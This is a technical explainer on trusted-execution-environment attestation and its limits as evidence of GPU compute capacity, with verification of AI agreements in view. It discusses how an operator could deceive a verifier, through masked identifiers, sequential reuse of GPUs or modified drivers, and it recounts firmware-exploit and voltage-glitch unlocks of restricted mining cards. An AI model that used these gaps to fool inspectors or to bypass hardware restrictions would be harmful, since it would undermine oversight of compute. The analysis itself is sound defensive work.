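# Trusted execution environment attestation as evidence of hardware compute capacity

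## What is a trusted execution environment, and how does remote attestation work?

In remote attestation, a computer sends a signed account of its hardware and software state to a distant party, who checks it before relying on the machine. On current server chips, the account comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of the processor that its maker designs to withstand attacks even by the machine's operator. Both are used mainly in cloud computing. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, defines confidential computing as protecting data during processing with a hardware-based, attested TEE.

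Remote attestation is useful when someone needs to check a machine they cannot physically inspect, such as a customer renting a server in another country. Everything the customer learns about the machine arrives over a network through software the operator controls. An operator with full privileges can make that software falsely report a newer processor, a patched operating system, or a program that isn't running. Staff vetting and access audits help, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's technology, that these controls are administrative rather than cryptographic and leave the operator's power over the machine intact. Inspectors of an AI agreement would face the same problem with a less friendly operator. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post for a fellowship of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria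 Z (2026) writes that TEEs are attractive in that setting because the inspector gets information from the chip itself rather than from whoever operates it.

The prover is the party whose machine is being examined, and the verifier is the party that checks the evidence. The verifier must still trust the chip and the company that made it, but does not have to rely on the operator's word.

### Isolation, memory encryption and measurement

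On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, can read and write all of their memory. A TEE prevents this with hardware checks on memory access. In AMD's version, the processor keeps a table that records, for each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, which virtual machine owns the page and at what address it should appear. The processor checks the table whenever a virtual machine accesses its private memory, and a mismatch raises a fault. According to Asad and colleagues, this guarantees that the virtual machine either reads the value it last wrote or gets an exception.

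Access checks inside the processor don't protect data in main memory, which sits on separate chips connected by wires, so TEEs also encrypt that data. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes how the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, computes on the plain data in isolation, and encrypts the result on its way back out. AMD puts the encryption engine in the memory controller, on the same chip as the processor cores. A small separate processor on that chip generates a new key for every virtual machine and never releases it to the hypervisor. The operator can still see when the virtual machine runs and which memory pages it accesses.

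Neither mechanism tells an outsider which program is running behind the barrier. That is the job of the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, which the hardware records. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. AMD's security processor builds the measurement while it loads the virtual machine, folding each page of initial memory into a running total:

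*D*ₙ = H( *D*ₙ₋₁ ‖ H(pageₙ) ‖ addressₙ ‖ typeₙ ‖ permissionsₙ )

Here H is the hash function SHA-384, *D* is the running total and ‖ means "joined to". Each step includes the previous total, so changing a single byte or the order of the pages changes the final value. The measurement typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, its operating system kernel and the options passed to it, and the processor's initial state. It does not cover anything loaded later, such as files on a disk or code from the network. Intel's design stores the launch measurement in a build-time register and has separate run-time registers, to which later stages of the software can add their own hashes.

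### From enclaves to virtual machines and GPUs

A mobile-phone standard first formalised the TEE in 2006, according to ANSSI, but many phone designs offer no remote attestation of the code inside them. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) popularised attested remote execution. SGX protects part of a single program. The developer splits the application into a sensitive part, which runs in an "enclave", and a part that deals with the operating system. A small enclave is easier to review than a whole system, but most developers did not want to rebuild their applications, so they used frameworks that place entire programs inside an enclave and lost that advantage. SGX also handled large memories and heavy data traffic poorly and did not support GPUs.

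Confidential virtual machines removed most of these obstacles by running a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside the TEE, so existing software works without modification. AMD introduced the approach with its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) line. The first version gave each virtual machine its own memory key, the next encrypted the contents of processor registers, and the current one, SEV-SNP, added the ownership table described above. Intel's counterpart is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). An Intel white paper lists the processor, a few Intel-signed software modules and a "quoting enclave" that signs reports as trusted, and the host operating system, the machine's start-up firmware and the platform administrator as untrusted. The quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, and the TDX specification (Intel, 2025) still describes SGX-based signing, so SGX remains one of TDX's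 roots of trust. ANSSI noted in October 2025 that none of these server platforms had yet been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

The GPU matters more than the CPU for questions about computing power, because it does most of the AI arithmetic. NVIDIA had authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the Volta generation. With Hopper, the generation of the H100, it added an on-chip root of trust and a start-up sequence that can be attested, and offered the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that this mode requires a confidential virtual machine under TDX or SEV, which holds the driver and agrees on secret keys with the GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU then encrypt the data they exchange, because the link between them runs through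 parts of the system the operator controls.

NVIDIA publishes few details about this confidential mode, so outsiders have had to reconstruct much of what they know about it. Gu and colleagues tested the GPU's firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte window through which a host normally sees an H100's control registers, which took about 4.2 million reads. Roughly 8 per cent of the reads returned a value with the mode off, compared with 0.02 per cent (1,042 reads) with it on. The team could not tell what the registers that remained readable do, and asked NVIDIA to explain.

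Protection also differs by generation. The H100, a Hopper GPU, does not encrypt its on-package memory (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025) and relies on the difficulty of tapping a chip's internal wiring. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a multi-GPU mode on Hopper that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine and leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic. Even on Blackwell, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a tenant cannot yet tie the software that configures the switches between GPUs to the attestation evidence.

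### One attestation, in order

Remote attestation also uses digital signatures and certificates. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device.

The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once. Software in the prover's TEE passes the nonce to the hardware when it requests a report, and the hardware includes it in the signed report. Without a nonce, the operator could replay one good report for years, even after changing the software or selling the machine. The field that holds the nonce, 64 bytes long on AMD's chips, can instead hold a hash of the nonce and the public key of an encrypted connection. This also gives the verifier evidence that the connection ends inside the attested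 virtual machine, so the operator cannot present a good report and then read the traffic in ordinary software outside it.

Next, the hardware assembles a report containing the measurement and facts about the platform, such as firmware versions and whether debugging is on. On AMD's chips, the virtual machine requests the report from the security processor through an encrypted channel that protects the request from the hypervisor. Having the hardware assemble the report prevents the simplest cheat, in which the operator's software writes a favorable description of itself.

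The chip then signs the report with its attestation key. Any change to the report on its way to the verifier invalidates the signature, and a computer without the right chip, or a program imitating one, doesn't have the key. AMD derives the key from secrets fused into each chip at the factory and from the firmware's version numbers, so a chip has a different key for each firmware version. If an operator goes back to old, flawed firmware, the signing key's certificate therefore lists the old version. NVIDIA's GPUs similarly derive the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of their firmware.

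Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a well-formed report, so the verifier must establish that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It does this by following the certificate chain. On AMD's platform, a key for the processor family signs the chip's certificate, and AMD's root key signs the family key's certificate. An NVIDIA GPU has a chain of five certificates, running from the attestation key through the device identity up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier must already hold its own copy of the root, because an attacker who could substitute a false root could build a false chain beneath it. The verifier also checks with the manufacturer whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain, which catches keys already known to be compromised.

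After confirming that a genuine chip signed a fresh report, the verifier checks whether the chip is running the right software. It compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that the expected software should produce. This catches an operator who runs a modified program on genuine hardware. Somebody must compute the reference value beforehand, which is difficult because the software has to build identically, byte for byte, every time. Even a timestamp embedded in one file can change the hash. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of acceptable values for its GPU firmware. Because the comparison happens after the virtual machine has started, AMD also lets the software's owner sign the expected measurement in advance. The security processor then refuses to start anything that doesn't match it.

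In the last step, the verifier checks the report against its policy, because an accurate report can still describe an unacceptable machine, such as one with debugging enabled or firmware with a known vulnerability. The policy sets the minimum firmware version, the permitted settings and, where it matters, which chips qualify. The customer sends data or secrets only after the machine passes. When a confidential virtual machine uses a GPU, the verifier follows the attestation procedure for both, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after its attestation chain has been verified.

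The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the number. The values in the report may be much older. For example, a report signed in June can contain a launch measurement taken in March.

### The roles in RFC 9334

The vocabulary for remote attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) describes a model that applies to any manufacturer's chips. The document is informational and does not prescribe a message format.

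| Role | In plain words | For a rented GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The prover's machine, which produces the evidence | The confidential virtual machine and its GPU |
| Verifier | Whoever checks the evidence | The customer's software, or a checking service |
| Relying party | Whoever acts on the verdict | The customer, about to send data |
| Endorser | Whoever vouches for the hardware | AMD, Intel or NVIDIA, through certificates |
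| Reference value provider | Whoever supplies the expected hashes | NVIDIA for GPU firmware, the software's builder for the rest |
| Verifier owner and relying party owner | Whoever writes the rules for checking and for acting | The customer's security staff |

One organisation can hold several roles. For example, Intel runs a service that attests a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in one workflow, so it is both the endorser of the processor and the verifier of the combined system (Intel, 2026).

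The evidence can reach the relying party by two routes. In the "passport" arrangement, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the "background check" arrangement, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. The passport arrangement saves effort when many parties need the same check, but the machine can keep showing an old result after it has changed, so the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

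Birkholz and colleagues also warn about policies that accept every device from a given maker. A company may want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, rather than every healthy laptop of the same brand. Anyone counting machines likewise needs to identify which chips responded, as well as confirm that they were genuine.

Despite the shared vocabulary, evidence still differs between platforms. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observe in *TrustMee* that each platform has its own format and needs its own checking code, and that cloud providers add another wrapper around the evidence. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines as four platforms because the evidence from each differs between Microsoft's Azure cloud and a bare server.

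### Units of compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Work is counted in FLOPs, and speed is measured in FLOPs per second, written FLOP/s. The market deals mostly in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so working out how many operations were performed also requires knowing the model of GPU and how hard it worked.

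*N* GPUs, each with a top speed of *r* FLOP/s, can perform at most *N* × *r* × *T* FLOP in time *T*. They actually perform *u* × *N* × *r* × *T*, where the utilisation *u* is between 0 and 1. For example, a GPU with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Over 30 days (720,000 GPU-hours), a thousand of them can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a job running at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 10²⁴.

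A record of completed work does not establish how much compute capacity a party has. Five hundred GPUs running for 60 days supply as many GPU-hours as 1,000 of the same GPUs running for 30 days, so a record of total work cannot distinguish the smaller cluster from the larger one. An idle cluster has its full capacity but no work to record. A finished computation is evidence that some machines once performed it, but not that they will be free next month. A capacity claim is the statement that a given party has at least a given quantity of compute available for a given time. It therefore needs evidence that together covers the number of machines, their speed, who possesses them and when they are available.

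Attestation was designed to verify which software runs on which genuine chip, not to measure compute capacity. No step in the exchange above times a calculation or counts operations. The chip makers also don't guarantee availability. On AMD's platform, the hypervisor still decides when a virtual machine runs and can starve it of processor time without changing the launch measurement. RFC 9334 would allow broader evidence, since it doesn't prescribe what evidence contains and lists telemetry as one possibility. But confidential hardware has tended to restrict such data. NVIDIA's GPUs have counters that measure how code performs, but the full confidential mode turns them off because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer is computing.

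## What does a valid report say about the hardware, and what does it leave out?

A valid attestation report identifies the type of chip that signed it, usually the individual chip, and the firmware the chip was running. It doesn't show how fast the chip is or how much work it can do. Some fields contain values that the machine's operator chose, and the chip signs these along with everything else, so a verifier needs to know who supplied each value.

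### Chip model and device identity

The report format that AMD specified in January 2025 includes the processor's family, model and stepping, three numbers that identify a chip design and its revision. AMD's firmware fills them in, and the operator can't change them. But AMD sells the same design with different numbers of cores enabled, so two processors with very different capacities can have the same three numbers.

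Intel's TDX quote has no model field, so the verifier uses the accompanying certificate, in which Intel records a code for the processor's family and platform type. For an NVIDIA GPU, the verifier's software converts the signed report into named claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a hardware model and a unique device identifier among them, and the operator can't change either without invalidating a signature. Blackwell GPUs produce the same claims as Hopper GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

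A model claim can still be too coarse to determine a GPU's speed. The H200 and both main versions of the H100 use the same processor, the GH100, but the two H100 versions have different numbers of cores enabled. NVIDIA names its reference files for Hopper drivers after the GH100, and *GPU Claims* doesn't define how precisely the model string distinguishes between products. Converting a model into FLOP/s therefore requires first checking which products share the string.

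Device identity matters most to someone counting machines, and on AMD's platform the operator can withhold it. The report has a field for an identifier unique to the chip, but a system-wide setting can replace it with zeros. Cloud providers that don't want customers to recognise individual processors can also have reports signed with a different type of key that AMD issues to them. Asad and colleagues explain that the certificate for such a key omits the chip identifier but still proves that a genuine AMD chip with a given firmware version signed the report. That is enough for a customer who only wants to protect data, but someone counting machines can't tell whether a hundred reports without identifiers came from a hundred processors or from one.

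Counting the other identifiers in the evidence doesn't give the number of processors. Each confidential virtual machine on AMD's platform has its own random report ID, but one processor can run many virtual machines. Intel's certificate identifies a platform, which can contain more than one processor. An AMD virtual machine can also move to another server if its policy permits migration. It keeps its original launch measurement, but the new server's chip then signs its reports.

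### Firmware versions, settings and free-form fields

Operators have less influence over firmware versions. AMD's report lists the version now running, the version at launch, the oldest version the operator can go back to, and the version the chip used to derive its signing key. The hypervisor sets the last of these, but the firmware rejects any value above the installed version. An operator can therefore make the firmware look older than it is, but not newer.

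The chip signs two other fields in AMD's report without checking whether their contents are true. The hypervisor supplies 32 bytes when it launches the virtual machine, and software inside the virtual machine fills the 64-byte field that normally carries the nonce. Either field could contain a hash of the statement "this server has eight GPUs", but the signature would prove only that the hypervisor or the virtual machine had supplied the hash. The host can also request a report without involving the virtual machine, but AMD marks these reports and fills the nonce's field with zeros, so they can't include a verifier's nonce to show that they are fresh.

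A few of the reported settings affect computing power. AMD's report, for example, shows whether the processor has simultaneous multithreading on, which lets each core run two threads at once. The operator controls this setting for the whole machine, but the virtual machine's owner can set a policy that forbids multithreading, and the firmware enforces the policy.

Intel's quote contains the version of the software module that manages confidential virtual machines, the launch measurement, four run-time registers, a debug flag and a list of the processor features that the virtual machine may use. The host chooses many of these settings when it creates the virtual machine, and the module records them. The feature list can show, for example, whether the virtual machine may use AMX, Intel's instructions for multiplying matrices, but not how many cores are available to run them. Like AMD's format,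 the quote has free-form fields for the host and the software inside the virtual machine.

NVIDIA's claims include the versions of the GPU's start-up firmware and driver, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. The driver version doesn't show that the driver is unmodified. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified driver. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its start-up firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver itself. The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the CPU's report has to cover it. Programs get the number of GPUs and their current speed from the driver, so a modified driver could supply false capacity figures alongside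 a valid GPU report.

The GPU's report does depend partly on its physical hardware, because the measurements include fuses. An NVIDIA advisory describes Hopper GPUs that the company repaired by programming fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels. This changed the GPUs' measurements, so they failed attestation with older drivers. From driver version 550.127.05 onwards, both repaired and unrepaired GPUs pass. NVIDIA says that the repaired GPUs operate normally but gives no figure for their memory bandwidth. A verifier who sees only that the measurements matched can't tell whether a GPU has all its memory channels enabled.

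### How a GPU enters confidential mode

Gu and colleagues reconstructed how an H100 starts in confidential mode. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted messages between the drivers and the GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The host switches the mode on. The GPU stores this setting in a small memory chip and applies it at the next reset.

The on-chip root of trust is a small security processor that starts from code in read-only memory. Some boards have an external chip that also checks this processor's firmware. The driver then sends the firmware for a second processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the first part of that firmware before running it, and that part checks the remainder. These checks stop altered firmware but not an old, flawed version that NVIDIA signed, so the verifier still needs the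 GPU's firmware measurements.

Next, the driver and the GPU's management processor derive 44 keys from a shared secret. Of these, 32 protect bulk data moving through the GPU's eight copy engines, and the other 12 protect management messages, error reports and commands. The GPU also closes most of its memory to direct access from outside. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same research, gives 90 per cent as an example. Because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory either, each side leaves encrypted data in a shared buffer for the other to collect. After attestation succeeds, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready for work.

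In the experiments, this design protected the contents of the traffic better than the information that accompanies it. The driver encrypts its management commands but leaves the queue information around them readable. The host can also change that information, which could make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands. The team logged 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the management processor. The largest took noticeably longer, so an observer could infer something about their size. The signals sent to the driver when the GPU finishes erasing memory were also unprotected.

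Several parts of the system remain undocumented. An NVIDIA talk attributes attestation to one of the GPU's security processors, while the company's patents attribute it to another. The software that sends users' calculations to the GPU is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could only suggest how it protects those calculations. The raw attestation report consists of 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the firmware and driver. NVIDIA's reference files label the records only by number, so an outsider can check that they all match without knowing what most of them measure.

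Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes a claim that shows whether a GPU's confidential mode is on, but warns that the claim attests only to the GPU's driver, not to the whole device. Intel considers it more secure to attest the CPU and GPU together than the GPU alone. Xia and Yu (2026) have drafted a common format for the combined results of TDX machines and NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft Azure, to show the integrity and confidentiality of the whole environment. Combining the results in one document doesn't prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same server.

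### Core counts and partitioned GPUs

None of the three reports has a field for the number of cores. AMD's comes closest, because a verifier can use it to infer how many virtual processors the virtual machine started with. The report's launch measurement covers the initial state of those processors, so the verifier has to enter the correct number to compute a matching value.

However, the hypervisor can run several virtual processors in turn on a single physical core. On AMD's chips, it can also restrict a virtual machine to certain groups of cores, and no field in the report records this. Software inside the virtual machine can't determine how many physical cores it can use, because the hypervisor supplies many of the processor details available to it. AMD's firmware checks these details for out-of-range or unsafe values, but this doesn't establish how many cores are free.

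GPUs raise a similar problem. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into smaller isolated ones, and its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines share a GPU. *GPU Claims* lists no claim that shows whether either feature is in use.

Google Cloud's software interface accepts three types of NVIDIA evidence, covering a single GPU assigned to a virtual machine, several GPUs assigned together, and the Protected PCIe mode for multi-GPU servers, but it has no type for a GPU partition. A virtual machine that passes one of these checks therefore probably has whole GPUs, although the verifier infers this from what the software supports and not from a signed statement. One of the 64 unexplained records might change when a GPU is partitioned, but NVIDIA's public documents don't settle this. If a partition could obtain its own report, the device identifier would presumably be that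 of the whole chip, so a verifier could detect two partitions presented as two GPUs, but only by comparing the identifiers in both reports.

### Speed, links and other chips

The reports also leave out the chip's current clock speed and power limit. AMD's report has a flag for Running Average Power Limit, but it shows only whether the feature is off, not the limit in watts. AMD's security processor can separately give a virtual machine the frequency of its time-stamp counter, which software uses to keep time, but that frequency isn't the cores' current speed. For GPUs, Gu, Stephen and colleagues assume that an operator can change settings through ordinary administration tools or the server's separate management controller. None of NVIDIA's claims would show that the operator had lowered a GPU's power limit to half its rated value.

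A valid report also leaves out sustained throughput and competing workloads. A processor produces the same kind of report whether a virtual machine has the processor to itself or shares it with dozens of others.

Attestation gives only partial information about the links between chips. One optional NVIDIA claim identifies a GPU's connections to the NVSwitch chips that join the GPUs in a server. The switches also produce their own attestation reports, which NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* covers. Together, these can help a verifier determine which GPUs share a switch. They don't show how much data the links are carrying or could carry, or cover the network between servers, which large training runs need.

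A report also does not show how many other chips its owner has. Gu and colleagues' test server contained eight H100s, but the software at the time supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A report from that GPU would have been equally valid if the other seven sockets had been empty. Eight reports with different identifiers would show that there are at least eight GPUs, but no number of reports can rule out additional ones.

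NVIDIA uses evidence other than the attestation report when it needs an inventory. The deployer confirms the GPU model and count on NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for documenting confidential servers. The server model on the form comes from the hardware's bill of materials, and the firmware version comes from a command run on the machine.

### Why availability is outside the threat model

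A TEE leaves the operator in control of the machine. The hypervisor can deprive a virtual machine of processor time, limit its memory and network speed, pause it or shut it down. Asad and colleagues write that availability "cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch". They describe its exclusion from the TEE's guarantees as part of the architecture, not a gap that a later version will close. They advise customers who need availability to use redundancy, several cloud providers or service contracts.

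The GPU's threat model has the same exclusion. Gu, Stephen and colleagues assume that an operator can move a GPU from one virtual machine to another or pull it out of the server, and they generally treat physical removal as a denial-of-service attack. When a GPU is reassigned, NVIDIA's design erases its memory and keys before the next user can access them. A GPU could therefore pass attestation and be working for someone else minutes later without any protection failing.

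This exclusion makes sense for the customer confidential computing was designed for. If the operator stops the machine, the customer loses time, but the data stays secret and the customer can switch to another operator. But the operator is often the one making a capacity claim, and the verifier wants to rule out the possibility that the operator stops or slows the machine.

The table brings the evidence together. The middle column assumes that the verifier has identified the exact product and looked up its specifications.

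| Shown | Shown only by inference from the chip model | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine AMD, Intel or NVIDIA chip signed the report | Maximum FLOP/s | Throughput on a real workload |
| Chip design or GPU model | Number of cores in the product | Cores that the virtual machine can actually use |
| Individual chip or platform, unless the operator masks it | | Other chips that the same party owns |
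| Firmware versions, and whether debugging is on | Rated clock speed and power limit | Current clock speed and power limit |
| Whether the GPU's measurements match approved values | Memory size and bandwidth as sold | Current memory bandwidth |
| Multithreading setting, on AMD | Threads that the whole processor can run | Competing workloads |
| Some connections between GPUs and switches, where the evidence includes them | Rated speed of the links | Working links between servers |
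| Software loaded at launch, in the CPU's report | | Whether the machine will be available later |

Based on the published evidence, a valid report does not show whether a GPU is whole or partitioned, although the supported configurations make a whole GPU more likely.

### Claims that GPU verification can't be faked

Companies that sell computing time on confidential GPUs sometimes describe verification in absolute terms. COCOON, a network in which GPU owners run AI models for others, uses Intel TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* says malicious hosts "cannot fake GPU attestation", because the verifier checks NVIDIA's signature. It also says attestation proves the GPU's specific model, for example that it is an H200 and not an H100, though NVIDIA's list of claims doesn't guarantee that much precision.

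The same page lists what attestation doesn't prove. The host can still disable the GPU, side channels may leak information, and a separate mechanism has to check that the right AI model is running. Another provider says in its customer guide that nobody can forge or bypass its GPU verification, but it excludes the security of the hypervisor, the host and guest operating systems, and the physical data centre.

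The claim about forgery is reasonable as long as the signing key stays inside the chip, but Asad and colleagues cite a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the signing keys of one generation of AMD processors. Even a perfect signature covers only what is in the report. In COCOON, the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU at startup and refuses to continue if the check fails, but the certificate that the remote customer sees doesn't include the result. The customer has to infer that the GPU passed from the fact that the right software started.

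## What would have to be true for a stated quantity of compute to be available?

Suppose a company claims to have 1,024 H100 GPUs available for the next 30 days and offers an attestation report from each as evidence. To convert the claim into operations, a verifier first needs the speed of one GPU. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) for the SXM version of the H100 in BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used in AI training. This figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the GPU skip multiplications by zeros in specially prepared data. Without sparsity, the datasheet speed is half as high, so the dense peak is about 989 TFLOP/s.

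Together, 1,024 such GPUs have a peak speed of about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so at 40 per cent utilisation the cluster would perform:

0.4 × 1,024 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × (2.592 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the company has already committed a quarter of the GPU-hours to someone else, the figure falls to about 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The earlier commitment could take up all the GPUs for 7.5 days, or 256 of them for the whole month. Both leave 552,960 of the 737,280 GPU-hours, but in the second case the new customer cannot run a job that needs all 1,024 GPUs at once. A drop in utilisation from 40 to 30 per cent would reduce the total FLOP by the same amount.

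The reports help establish how many GPUs there are and, through their model, their peak speed. They contain no evidence for the 40 per cent or the 30 days. The whole claim depends on seven conditions:

| Condition | Do the reports support it? | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are genuine | Yes | Confidence that the signing keys are still secret |
| They are distinct | With added assumptions | A device identity in every report, and only one identity per chip |
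| They are all present at the same time | With added assumptions | Simultaneous requests, and assurance that the company's own machines answered |
| They can sustain the assumed speed | No, only a rated peak | A measurement under load |
| Their connections are good enough for the job | Partly within a server, not between servers | Evidence about the network |
| The company hasn't promised them to anyone else | No | Sight of its other commitments |
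| They will stay available for the stated period | No | Repeated checks, or a contract with penalties |

### Counting distinct chips

NVIDIA's design makes counting GPUs fairly simple. Gu and colleagues describe how each GPU has a device identity key fused into it and a certificate that uniquely identifies the GPU. After validating the 1,024 reports, the verifier looks for duplicate identifiers. If there are none, and no one has extracted a key, at least 1,024 different GPUs signed the reports.

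The same check should detect partitioned GPUs. An H100 can be split into as many as seven instances, so 147 GPUs could supply 1,024 instances, but any reports from instances of the same GPU would presumably share an identifier.

Some attestation schemes prevent this kind of count by design. In direct anonymous attestation, a chip proves that it holds a credential issued only to genuine chips, but the proof doesn't reveal which chip it is. Intel built a scheme of this type, Enhanced Privacy ID, into some of its processors. Anonymity keeps the services that check a computer from tracking its owner. But if the reports are fully anonymous, 1,024 of them could come from one chip. AMD's option to leave the chip identifier out of a report creates the same problem.

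A scheme can let a verifier count chips without learning their permanent identities by giving each chip a pseudonym that the verifier recognises in repeated reports. But if each verifier sees a different pseudonym for the same chip, two verifiers can't tell whether they have counted the same chips. Alternatively, an intermediary that knows the permanent identities can issue anonymous certificates and keep the count itself, but every verifier then has to trust the intermediary's records.

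### Why resource tests have to be simultaneous

Without certified identities, a verifier has to distinguish machines by what they can do. Douceur analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that don't know each other share work. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. Douceur starts from the observation that two machines can directly prove they are separate only by performing a task that one could not perform alone.

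One such task is a computational puzzle in which the tester sends each supposed machine a different random number and a deadline. The machine has to find values that, when joined to this number and hashed, give an output ending in a required number of zeros. It can only search by trial and error, but the tester can check a solution with a single hash.

Even if everyone takes the test at once, a powerful machine can pass for several weak ones. Douceur proves that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can present ρ identities. NVIDIA's Hopper white paper lists a dense BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s for the older A100, less than a third of the H100's, so 342 H100s could pose as 1,024 A100s if the test were easy enough for an A100 to pass and the H100s could use their full speed advantage.

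If the tests take place one after another, the attacker can use the same machine to pass as any number of participants. With a ten-second test, a single GPU could pass 1,024 times in under three hours.

Storage is different, because a tester can give each participant a large amount of random data to keep and ask for new excerpts later. A participant that deletes the data to make room for another test will eventually fail. A processor, however, is free for a second test once the first ends, and Douceur calls this problem "insurmountable" for computation speed and communication bandwidth. Testing every GPU continuously would prevent this reuse, but would also use up the capacity the company is trying to sell.

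Douceur concludes that large networks can't reliably prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, but researchers have kept proposing resource tests. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes these tests as a minimal defence that is meant to discourage attacks but may still leave an attacker with enough identities to succeed.

Douceur mentions keys embedded in hardware as one alternative and points out that they rely on whoever certifies the keys, which for the H100s is NVIDIA. As long as NVIDIA certifies only one identity per chip and the keys stay secret, a GPU can't pose as a second GPU, however long the verifier waits between tests. Douceur also warns that an apparently unrelated change can undermine an implicit authority of this kind. His example is a privacy feature for internet addresses, which would have weakened a storage system that used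 those addresses to identify its members. Masking chip identifiers for privacy similarly makes chips harder to count.

Simultaneous requests are useful even when every GPU has a certified identity. A company could rent 512 GPUs in the morning and a different 512 in the afternoon, and produce 1,024 reports with different identifiers without ever having more than 512 GPUs at once. To prevent this, the verifier can send a different nonce to every GPU at the same moment and accept only replies that arrive within a short window. If all 1,024 reply in time, they were switched on and reachable together, but they may not have been idle, because signing a report takes very little of a GPU's capacity. To test whether they were idle, the verifier would have to give all of them demanding work at once, as in a timed challenge.

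### Model names and actual speed

The name "H100" covers GPUs of different speeds. The SXM version has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of cores that do the arithmetic, and the version on a standard PCIe card has 114. The PCIe card's dense BF16 peak is about 756 TFLOP/s. If the company's 1,024 GPUs were PCIe cards, the 30-day figure at 40 per cent utilisation would be about 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as low as if they were SXM GPUs and the company had already sold a quarter of their time.

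A product can contain very different hardware from what its name suggests. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a restricted card made for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, uses the GA100, the same processor as the A100. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) says that NVIDIA has made almost 20 products from this processor by disabling different parts of it. The 8 GB version of the mining card physically contains about 80 GB of memory.

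*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk given in September at a hacker conference in Darmstadt, described how a group restored 200 TFLOP/s of computing performance and 64 GB of memory on a mining card by exploiting a flaw in NVIDIA's signed firmware. The group loaded several versions of the card's firmware onto an A100 sample card. They concluded from the A100's behaviour that the mining card's limits came from the firmware, not from defects or fuses on the chip.

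Measurements from other users broadly support the claim about speed. The NVIDIA forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* includes a July 2026 benchmark of eight unlocked cards. They averaged 171 TFLOP/s in BF16 and differed by less than 2.5 per cent. In FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, the unlock had raised the speed from 0.39 to 12.6 TFLOP/s. But the cards still reached only 44 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers, compared with a rated 624 trillion for the A100.

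Kate then attacked the chip physically. She disturbed its supply voltage to change its fuses, which unlocked up to 80 GB of memory and about 120 to 126 SMs, compared with 108 on a retail A100. Firmware therefore imposed most of the restrictions, as Krohn's group had concluded, but fuses imposed some of the rest. Ernicke reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that nine of the ten cards Kate examined gave the full 80 GB.

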